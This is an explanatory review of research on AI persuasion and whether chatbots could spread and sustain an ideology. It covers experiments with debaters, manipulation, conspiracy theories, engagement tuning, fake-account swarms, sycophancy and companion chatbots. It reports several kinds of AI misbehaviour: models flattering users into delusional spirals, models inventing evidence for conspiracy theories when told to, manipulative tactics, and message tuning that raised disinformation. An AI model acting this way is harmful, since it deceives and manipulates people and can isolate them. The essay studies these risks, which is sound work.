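Asking a model to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same prompt on newer models in experiments with 19,145 Americans. The prompt made Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more persuasive, but the share of people whom OpenAI's GPT-4.1 won over fell from 17 percentage points to 13. Across the four models in that experiment, the prompt made no overall difference. Newer models may already offer plenty of facts when simply asked to persuade,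 in which case asking for more could make their replies tedious.

### Knowing the listener

Fears about AI propaganda often centre on microtargeting, tailoring a message to one person or a small group. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) reports that most scholars think microtargeting works. Critics doubt the assumption behind it, that different people respond differently to the same message. If an argument that convinces a farmer convinces a nurse equally well, knowing which of them is listening doesn't help much.

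*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of using GPT-4 to change people's views on immigration or on teachers' political views in the classroom, with about 3,700 American participants. One group read a general message, and another read a message tailored to them. A third group argued with the chatbot for six turns. In the fourth, the chatbot offered no arguments and asked questions that might lead people to find their own reasons for changing their minds. All four approaches moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and none of the other three clearly beat the general message.

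This appears to conflict with Hackenburg's finding that a conversation is 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message. But Argyle's effects were so small that an advantage of that size would add only 1 or 2 points, and Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more. They would also have missed the gain of less than half a point that Hackenburg measured for personalisation.

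The personal information in these studies came from short questionnaires. A chatbot that someone has confided in every day for a year would have far more, including their worries, but neither study tested whether that would make it more persuasive. The results do show that a campaign gains little by giving a chatbot a voter's age, party and opinions.

### Against champion debaters

A chatbot's effect matters more to campaigns if it is larger than that of the methods they already use. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a conversation with AI raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate for college by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video. The format may explain much of the difference, because the video lasted a minute at most, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words.

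*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* makes a fairer comparison, because the humans also held conversations. Its four experiments cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The weakest human persuaders were ordinary crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. The researchers found better ones by holding a four-round tournament among 1,154 people and keeping roughly the best tenth. They also hired professional canvassers and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

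| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially disagreed with the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average.

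The debaters' coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

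Holding the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed did close the gap. It normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words after about a minute and a half. Under the limits, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it exactly tied with the coached debaters. The AI's lead over some of the world's best debaters therefore came from the amount it could write.

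The experiment made it hard for the human debaters to keep up with the AI, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply. AI's lead might also shrink in a spoken conversation, since people speak several times faster than the debaters wrote. The debaters were also strangers, whereas a friend or a priest would have the listener's trust.

It is still unclear why more claims persuade more people. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular listener cares about. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing what is on it. Listeners were poor at spotting errors. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had lied, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

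In the last experiment, the researchers gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, so AI was more than three times as effective. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but AI's lead of about 15 pence is too large to be due to chance.

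### Fear, guilt and doubt

A campaign that didn't care about honesty might try emotional pressure instead of facts. Google DeepMind tested this with its model Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments on public policy, investments and food supplements. In one group, the researchers gave the chatbot a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In another, they gave it the same goal but told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read one-sided arguments on cards.

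In the policy experiments, 30.3 percent of the chatbot's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8 percent when it wasn't. Both versions changed more minds than the cards, but the manipulative version did no better than the other. It did have an advantage on some measures in the other two subjects, investments and supplements. Gemini was most effective with investments and least effective with supplements, where the version not instructed to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. The supplement cards looked like reviews by ordinary users, which may have made them unusually convincing.

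People were less likely to change their minds when the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it disparaged an outside group or made them doubt the world around them. These are only correlations, and the chatbot may have turned to guilt when a conversation was already going badly. Still, disparaging an outside group resembles the division into pure and impure that Robert Jay Lifton described in thought reform, and making people doubt the world around them resembles the distrust that sustains self-sealing beliefs.

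### Conspiracy theories, for and against

Conspiracy theories are a good test of whether true claims are easier to argue persuasively than false ones, since nearly all of these theories are false. Earlier experiments showed that AI could talk believers out of them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it.

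A version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against the theory and raised it by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory. The ordinary version, with OpenAI's safeguards in place, gave almost the same results. After the chatbot supplied invented evidence, one participant went from 49 to 99 percent sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. People who heard the case for a theory also rated the chatbot as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger. But the truth was more likely to produce large changes. In the first experiment, 16 percent of those who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for one.

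The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still reduced belief about as well, but the increase in belief it could produce fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. In about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory instead. In the rest, it could still mislead people by arranging true facts to imply something false, which a fact-checker who examines one claim at a time would miss.

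This result seems to contradict Hackenburg's finding that fabricated information doesn't help. The difference in topics may explain this. Most political positions have some true facts in their favour, so a chatbot can argue for them without inventing any. True facts that suggest the moon landing was faked are harder to find. Compared with an ordinary political campaign, an engineered ideology built on false claims would probably depend more on a model that will produce false information.

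In the final experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite being instructed to argue for it, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a model that resists this kind of instruction, but the developers of the other three models hadn't done so.

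Beliefs that had just changed were also easy to change back. In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. The participant who had been 99 percent sure about the aircraft ended up at 10 percent. However, the correction came immediately, and a movement would be unlikely to offer its own recruits one.

People were more careful about what they would say in public than about what they believed privately. In the final experiment, they drafted a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by about 24 percentage points. That share rose by at most 9 points with any model when the chatbot argued for the theory.

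Facts are also scarce in the first days after a shocking event. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both cases, talking to a chatbot lowered belief in a conspiracy by about 7 points. After the attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the chatbot relied less on evidence, asked more questions and more often urged people not to draw conclusions yet. Facts are therefore not the only thing that can change people's minds, although the effect was smaller than in the experiments on established theories.

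### What is left months later

A month after their conversations, people in Hackenburg's and Lin's experiments still showed roughly a third or more of the original effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has the longest follow-up, done in September 2026, five to ten months after participants had talked to a persuader. Among the 2,782 who answered questions about policy, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The people who had discussed Save the Children received another £1 about four and a half months later, and by then neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

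Together, these studies suggest that most of the fading happens early and that whatever survives the first weeks may last a long time. If an effect shrank to 40 percent of its size every month, almost nothing would be left after ten months, but about 15 percent of AI's original effect remained. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues. The survival of even a small effect also makes it less likely that participants were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

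The evidence is mixed on whether these conversations reduce belief in conspiracy theories about later events. Two months after the attempt on Trump's life, a second gunman turned up at his golf course. People who had talked to the chatbot about the first attempt had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second would stay hidden. But in the Kirk experiment, the conversation had no detectable effect on what people believed a month later about an attack on a Mormon church in Michigan, though it left them slightly less inclined to believe in conspiracies in general.

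Nobody yet knows whether repeating the conversation would stop the effect from fading, as a congregation's weekly meetings might. Still, even a 2-point effect is impressive ten months after a single chat with a stranger.

### One opinion at a time

Nearly all of these experiments recruited people online and paid them to take part. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in Lin's experiments also knew the AI would try to persuade them. They gave the chatbot their attention for ten minutes or so, and no rival persuader interrupted. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have such demanding political conversations in their own time. Those who did might also be warier. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting misconceptions about economics when people saw it as politically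 biased. A movement would find it hard to make its own chatbot look neutral.

Most of the experiments measured agreement with a single position, such as a higher minimum wage, rather than a whole ideology. A few signs suggest that a change in one belief can spread to others. In Costello's first experiment, people the chatbot had persuaded of one conspiracy theory also became somewhat more inclined to believe others it hadn't mentioned. But Argyle's participants, who moved closer to their opponents on immigration or schools, generally didn't come to respect those opponents more.

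The closest any of these experiments came to a sacrifice was the donation experiment, in which people gave up part of a pound they had just received. The imaginary banking movement asks its members for a tenth of their income. None of these experiments measured whether anyone had adopted a new worldview. To find out whether a chatbot could lead someone to make that kind of commitment, researchers would have to track many connected beliefs and habits for months.

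## Can AI content be tuned so that people pass it on?

An ideology spreads by word of mouth only if its converts bring in other people, but a chat or message that convinces someone won't necessarily make them repeat it.

A program that tunes messages for the imaginary banking movement could therefore aim at three results. It could try to make readers more certain that the banks will collapse, or to make them forward the message, whether they believe it or just find it funny. It could also try to recruit people, the only one of the three results that counts towards the reproduction number, R. For example, a reader might bring a cousin to the weekly meeting, and the cousin might join and start inviting people too.

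Belief and sharing are related, but not closely. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) used three surveys that asked people whether they believed certain false claims and would share them. The correlation, which is 0 if two things are unrelated and 1 if they always rise together, was 0.61 for health claims, 0.42 for climate claims and 0.34 for political claims in South Korea.

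Changing someone's opinion also differs from getting them to act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots urge British adults to sign real petitions with their name and email address. In the larger of two experiments, the conversations raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the prompts that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Of the eight prompts, the one that told the chatbot to give information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting people to sign. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. A movement that chose messages for how well they changed opinions might therefore choose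 ones that are worse at getting people to act.

### Keeping whatever scores highest

The tuning is simple. A program writes several versions of a message, measures how people respond, and keeps the version with the best score or trains a model to write more like it. Then it repeats these steps. Suppose 1 percent of the first batch contains a false alarm about a particular bank, and these messages are twice as likely as the others to survive each round. After five rounds, about a quarter of the messages will contain a false alarm, even though nobody told the program to include one.

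Meta has run a version of this loop on real people. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes how the company trained a reward model on old Facebook ads that had run with several different texts but the same picture and target audience. The reward model learned to predict which text would get more clicks per view, and Meta then trained an ad-writing model to score well on it. In a ten-week trial with 34,849 American advertisers, those given the new model got 6.7 percent more clicks per view than those given a model trained to imitate good ads. Meta also had to penalize length, because the model tended to write ads that were too long.

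Meta's advertisers mostly care about sales, but Jiang and colleagues used clicks because purchases were too rare to give a clear signal. Recruits to a movement would be rarer still. Suppose one invitation recruits 1 percent of the people who receive it and another recruits 1.2 percent. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, the program would need to try each on about 43,000 people and wait to see who joined. If the movement's 5,000 members each approached 20 people a year, they could run one test a year. Finding out whether the recruits then brought in others would take longer. A designer would probably tune for clicks or shares and hope that these led to recruits.

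Shares are much easier to count, and software can learn to predict them. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a model built from the records of 2.5 million users of a platform with Chinese-language content. The model uses a person's past reactions to predict whether they will like, share, save or dislike a new item. Before showing a draft to anyone, a developer could use such a model to score how likely people are to share it.

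### What the winners learned

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether this kind of competition makes models less honest. They had two small open-source models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news. The model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or news story. Another AI model then played 20 different people, who each gave their thoughts and picked the message they preferred. In one method, the researchers trained the writing model on the winning messages. In the other, which they call text feedback, they also trained it to predict the simulated people's thoughts.

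The trained models usually beat the untrained versions, but not by much. After training with text feedback, Qwen won 57.5 percent of its social media contests against its untrained version, and Llama won 52.4 percent. El and Zou then had another model check about a thousand messages per task for harmful content, and compared a sample of its judgments with human ones. The judgments mostly agreed, but the model missed some messages that encouraged unsafe behaviour.

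| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after text feedback | Llama before | Llama after text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

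Nine of the ten figures rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The largest relative increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the rate of false posts rose 189 percent, from about 17 in a thousand to 48. Some of the errors were small. For example, one news article reported that a bombing in Pakistan had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80.

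Whether the falsehoods helped the models win is less clear. Llama's social media posts won more often after training but contained less disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won barely more than half their contests. When El and Zou repeated the work with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies, populist rhetoric and misleading sales pitches still increased. Disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and on social media it rose in only one of four cases. The experiments show that competition can make a model less truthful, but how much depends on the model and on who is judging.

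Real people judged only one of the trained models, on one task. They preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent, which closely matches its success with the simulated audience. Nobody has tested the campaign statements or social media posts on real people, who may know more about the news than the simulated readers and judge a false post more harshly. The simulated readers only said which of two messages they preferred, so even the social media task didn't measure sharing.

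A simulated audience might give misleading answers about what people would share. When Choi and colleagues had language models answer their surveys as each participant, the models exaggerated how closely sharing follows belief. They also gave too much weight to a person's attitudes and very little to whom that person talks to. A program that used such models to find messages that spread could choose convincing ones instead. It would also miss the friendships that mattered so much in the studies of religious conversion.

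### Does AI-made misinformation travel further?

On the social network X, users can attach corrections to misleading posts through Community Notes. A note appears publicly only if users with different viewpoints rate it helpful. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, collected 82,076 posts that received such notes between January 2023 and January 2025. About 7 percent contained AI-made material, usually images or videos.

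The AI-made posts were less believable but more popular. A language model, whose ratings largely agreed with those of human coders, put 77 percent of them in the lowest category of believability, compared with 62 percent of the other misleading posts. Yet they got about 16 percent more reposts than similar posts from similar accounts. They were also nearly twice as likely to be about entertainment, so many people may have passed them on for fun.

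However, AI-made posts also got 12 percent more views, so a view of an AI-made post was only about 3 percent more likely to lead to a repost. Before the researchers adjusted for differences between posts and accounts, it was about 17 percent less likely. The whole collection averaged roughly one repost for every 1,460 views. To keep spreading through reposts alone, a post would need about 1,460 more views from each repost, which is more than most people's accounts can bring in. This fits the earlier studies of online cascades, in which wide reach usually came from a large broadcast.

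*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer data, about 150,000 pairs of notes and posts on X up to January 2026. It counted a post as viral if its likes, reposts and replies put it in the top 1 percent for the month. AI-made images were 1.56 times as common among viral posts as among all the posts with images, and AI-made videos were 1.25 times as common. But people mostly responded to these posts with likes, while real pictures with false captions drew relatively more reposts and replies. Such pictures also made up 60 percent of the images, compared with 16 percent for AI-made ones.

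The results from Reddit are mixed. *When GenAI Meets Fake News* (2025) found that AI-made images sped up early resharing, but misinformation posts with AI-made images scored about 23,000 on average, compared with about 36,000 for other misinformation.

These studies can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that made a post popular, and the two on X include only posts that somebody noticed and corrected. They also didn't look for posts tuned for sharing. The figures describe how far AI-made material spreads now, and material that someone had seriously tried to optimise might spread further.

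### Faking a crowd

An operator could also make an idea look as if it had already spread. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities and memories, work towards a shared goal while varying what they say, and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. A swarm could post the same idea in many communities, matching each one's style, and use its accounts to like those posts. Readers would think that many independent people had reached the same conclusion.

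Agreement among independent people is good evidence, which is why faking it could work. If each person is twice as likely to report trouble at a bank when the bank is in trouble as when it isn't, ten independent reports multiply the odds of trouble by 1,024. If one operator wrote all ten, they deserve no more weight than a single report, and a sensible reader who can't tell that they share a source will be far too confident that the bank is in trouble.

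Parts of the argument have experimental support. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, had four small models reply to Reddit discussions as eight political characters, from far left to far right. The models stayed in character consistently, and Olejnik used only ordinary hardware and another small model to check the replies. The study did not test whether the replies persuaded anyone. Sasaki (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had a person and an AI participant chat by text with an AI persuader. People's attitudes shifted more when the AI participant gave in and less when it held out. People seem to take cues from software, though this experiment used only one AI listener, not a crowd.

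In Damon Centola's experiment with health forums, people followed the example of "health buddies" who were anonymous strangers. This is another reason for concern, because fake accounts could send the same signals. It would be harder to use fake accounts to replace the friend who invites a missionary home.

The larger effects are still forecasts. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that AI swarms might run millions of small tests, settle into communities for years and weaken trust in elections, but they call these harms "conditional claims that may materialize". They also note that in 2016, 1 percent of Twitter users saw 70 percent of the posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency, and that the posts had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that AI removes the limits of human labour. AI would certainly make posts cheaper to produce, but it is less clear that many more people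 would see them.

A fake crowd lasts only while someone operates it, unless real people start spreading the idea themselves, as Schroeder and colleagues expect some would.

### Do converts persuade anyone else?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people persuaded by AI go on to persuade others. Without one, nobody can estimate R, the average number of people each convert wins over, for an ideology that AI promotes. The chatbot experiments measure only how often AI itself persuades people.

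The closest study, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), had only 83 participants, who discussed whether economic growth helps the environment. Each talked first to a chatbot that always agreed with them, always disagreed or gave both sides, and then to a research assistant whose script began with disagreement and gradually moved towards consensus. People who had talked to the agreeable chatbot expressed agreement in 49 percent of their exchanges with the assistant, compared with 31 percent for those whose chatbot had always disagreed. A chatbot can therefore affect a person's next conversation, but having their views reinforced seems to have made people more accommodating, which is not how people usually behave when they are trying to convert others. Because the assistant followed a script, the study couldn't measure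 whether participants changed anyone's mind.

Other experiments have measured only what participants did themselves, not whether they persuaded anyone else. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked people what they would post about a conspiracy theory, and Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues counted signatures and donations.

Researchers could directly test whether AI persuasion passes from one person to another. They could randomly assign people to a persuasive chatbot or a neutral one, have each of them talk to a friend who had used neither, and measure the friend's opinion before and after. The effect would probably be small. If AI shifted people's opinions by 10 points and a tenth of that shift passed to their friends, the friends would shift by 1 point. With a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers would need about 6,000 friends in each group to detect this reliably. The largest persuasion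 experiments have included far more people than that. Researchers would then have to track whether the friends persuade others, because a movement keeps growing only if its new members bring in more people.

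## Can a chatbot win lasting loyalty?

A conversation with a chatbot can change an opinion, but most of the change fades within weeks. Churches and political parties hold on to people by meeting them repeatedly. A chatbot can do the same, at any hour and for years, and remember what each person said last time.

Repetition isn't enough by itself, since eight weeks of stealth persuasion hardly changed people's views on economic policy. If daily conversation builds commitment, the cause is probably something else, such as warmth, flattery or the gradual loss of other people to talk to.

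### How a habit could become a commitment

*Playing with the dials of belief* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) treats a chatbot's replies as testimony, like a neighbour's account of what happened in the street. Testimony is more likely to change someone's mind when the speaker seems reliable, and less likely to when the listener already firmly believes something else. Morrin and colleagues, most of them psychiatrists, argue that developers can make a chatbot seem more reliable without making it more accurate. They call the settings that do this "dials", and these include memory, warmth, readiness to agree, tailoring to the user, tone of voice and speed of reply.

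Suppose a member of the imaginary banking movement talks to its chatbot every night. The chatbot brings up what she told it in March about her father's lost pension, so it seems to know her. It is warm, so she comes to think of it as a friend. Each time she repeats an idea, it agrees, and she becomes a little surer. Its quick replies keep her up late, when she is tired and has nobody else to ask. She starts to see less of the friends who might have told her she was wrong, and the chatbot becomes her main way of testing her beliefs.

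Almost every step in this account is a hypothesis. Morrin and colleagues present no new data, and they offer their claims about what each dial does as predictions for others to test. For example, they predict that convictions will grow faster when a chatbot has more memory, and that beliefs will stay flexible when it gently challenges its users. They start from reports of people who became deluded during long exchanges with chatbots, but they acknowledge that the developing illness could have led to the long exchanges. Someone who is becoming ill and starting to find the world frightening may talk to a chatbot all night for reassurance.

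They also warn that an operator could use the dials to copy the tactics of cults. The chatbot could shower a user with praise and then withdraw it, ration access to itself, demand more and more, and encourage the user to drop old friends.

### Five agreeing replies

The effect of sycophancy is easier to work out than the effects of the other dials. Post-training often encourages it, because people tend to give higher ratings to replies that agree with them.

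Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10 percent chance that her bank is about to fail, or odds of 1 to 9. She mentions the idea to a chatbot, and it agrees. She treats this like the opinion of a well-informed friend, who would be twice as likely to agree if the idea were true as if it were false. Each agreeing reply then doubles her odds. After five such replies, her odds are 32 to 9, and she is 78 percent sure.

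If she knew that the chatbot agreed with everything, its replies would give her no evidence and she would stay at 10 percent. She might instead assume that it answers as her friend would half the time and agrees automatically the other half. If her friend would agree two times in three when the idea is true and one time in three when it is false, each agreeing reply should multiply her odds by only 1.25, and five of them would take her to about 25 percent. Her arithmetic is correct in all three cases, and only her assumption about the chatbot determines whether she ends up at 10, 25 or 78 percent.

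*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a longer version of this. The imaginary user reasons perfectly and starts undecided between a true claim and a false one, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In each round she voices an opinion, and the more she believes the false claim, the more likely she is to choose it. The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing towards the truth, and tells her about one of them. When it is honest, it picks one at random. When it is sycophantic, it says whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, even if it has to make something up, but she assumes it is always honest.

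Each piece of evidence multiplies her odds by 1.5, so she becomes 99 percent sure of the false claim once she has heard 12 more points for it than against it. With an honest chatbot, this happens in fewer than one conversation in a hundred. But if the chatbot is sycophantic and she happens to lean towards the false claim early on, she voices it more often, hears more support for it and leans further. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half of the users became 99 percent sure of the false claim. Even when it was sycophantic only a tenth of the time, users became that sure more often than with an honest chatbot.

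Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. One was to stop the chatbot from inventing evidence, so it could only choose which true fact to mention. The other was to tell the user that it might be sycophantic and let her work out how often from its replies. Each remedy made these spirals rarer but didn't end them. The informed user was safest with a chatbot that flattered her nearly all the time, because she soon noticed and ignored it. Moderate flattery was more dangerous. When they combined the remedies, a chatbot that chose among true facts misled the informed user more often than one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to notice.

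The simulated user never asks a friend, reads a newspaper or gets bored, so the model can't show how often real people spiral. It shows only that careful reasoning doesn't fully protect them. Real people may also fail to act on their suspicions. Chandra and colleagues describe two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiralling. Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, had come to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. He cut ties with his family on his chatbot's advice.

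### Flattery in experiments

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how readily 11 language models take the user's side. The researchers collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only cases where the forum had decided they were. In 51 percent of these cases, the models told the poster they were not at fault.

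In one of two experiments, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who got a sycophantic version were more convinced that they had been right, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to this stated willingness after a single session, which doesn't show that they needed the chatbot. Still, someone who repairs fewer quarrels may end up with fewer friends, which would be one route to the isolation that Morrin and colleagues worry about.

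Flattery also seems to affect political views. Morrin and colleagues cite experiments by Rathje and others in which short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people more extreme and more certain in their political attitudes. Participants tended to see the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased.

However, sycophancy is poorly suited to spreading a doctrine, because it strengthens whatever the user already leans towards. In Chandra's simulations, the chatbot that always flattered made as many people certain of the truth as of the falsehood. A sycophantic chatbot will agree with a member of the banking movement who says that a collapse is coming, but also with one who says that the movement is a fraud.

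To keep its members, the movement would need a chatbot that flatters them while holding firm on the doctrine. This seems possible because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, a model can contradict what people say and still tell them what they want to hear. For example, when someone confesses to a mistake, the model may reply that they did the right thing. A chatbot could tell a doubter that only a thoughtful person would ask such a question, and then argue that the doctrine is true.

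### A month with a warm chatbot

Two large trials have followed people through four weeks of daily conversation. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of a chatbot's warmth. They found a pattern in the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, that made it behave more like someone looking for a relationship. By adding or subtracting this pattern at different strengths, they made five versions, from cold and formal to very affectionate. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. Some people discussed personal matters and others British politics, and only some of the chatbots could remember earlier sessions.

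In the first session, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet those with warm chatbots felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and their sadness grew over the month while their sense of being understood declined. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern that researchers also see in addiction, and they found it in 23 percent of participants.

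Some of those people would have shown the pattern with any chatbot. The researchers estimate that one extra person in every 11 shows it when the chatbot is warm and used for personal conversation, rather than cold and used for politics. If the banking movement made that switch for its 5,000 members, about 450 additional members would want the chatbot more and like it less after a month.

People became most attached to the moderately warm version, and the warmest one put some people off. The typical model released in 2025 was a little cooler than the moderately warm version. Memory mostly made no difference, although people clearly noticed when the chatbot had it. Morrin and colleagues expect memory to matter a great deal. A month may be too short for shared memories to count. People also had the impression that warm chatbots remembered them when they didn't.

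At the end of the trial, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 percent did. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to it only once, the odds of saying goodbye were about half as high. This is a sign of attachment, though saying goodbye took only a few moments.

Over the month, people who talked to warm chatbots also moved about 5 points further towards believing that AI really is conscious than people who talked to cold ones, although nobody had set out to argue for this. In the single-conversation group, the difference was less than 1 point a month later and could have been due to chance. The warm versions talked as if they had feelings and experiences, and some people seem to have gradually taken this at face value. Most participants still didn't believe that AI is conscious, but a companion's manner can evidently change what people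 believe about the world, at least when the belief is about the companion itself.

In the other trial, researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, by text or in one of two voices (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). Those who used it longest were lonelier at the end, spent less time with other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers accounted for their scores earlier in the trial. But participants chose how long to talk, so growing loneliness may have led some of them to use it more. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

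Most people in the MIT trial didn't become dependent. After the first week their average dependence score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, and they used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day. The situation that causes most concern is a lonely person talking to a chatbot for hours every night, which few experiments could ethically reproduce.

| Feature | How it might build commitment | What the experiments found |
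|---|---|---|
| Warmth | The chatbot seems like a friend | More attachment, with a peak at moderate warmth (Kirk and colleagues) |
| Memory | The chatbot seems to know the user | Mostly no effect over four weeks (Kirk and colleagues) |
| Flattery | The user grows surer and comes back | More conviction and trust after one session (Cheng and colleagues) |
| Voice | The chatbot seems more present | Less dependence than with text, for the same time spent (Fang and colleagues) |
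| Constant availability | The user talks longer and checks less | Heavier users were more dependent, but the cause is unclear (Fang and colleagues) |
| Withdrawal from people | Nobody corrects the user | Heavier users saw people less, but the cause is unclear (Fang and colleagues) |

### Spirals in real conversations

Records of ordinary use can show things that trials can't, including conversations that went badly wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, during one week of December 2025. Another copy of Claude classified the conversations, and its ratings were usually close to those of human judges. Two of the paper's four researchers work at Anthropic.

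About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. In about one in 2,000, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 50,000 such cases daily. In the conversations that carried a risk of distortion, Claude often enthusiastically confirmed what the user had suggested, and the user then suggested something bigger. This was far more common than Claude making things up, which was rare.

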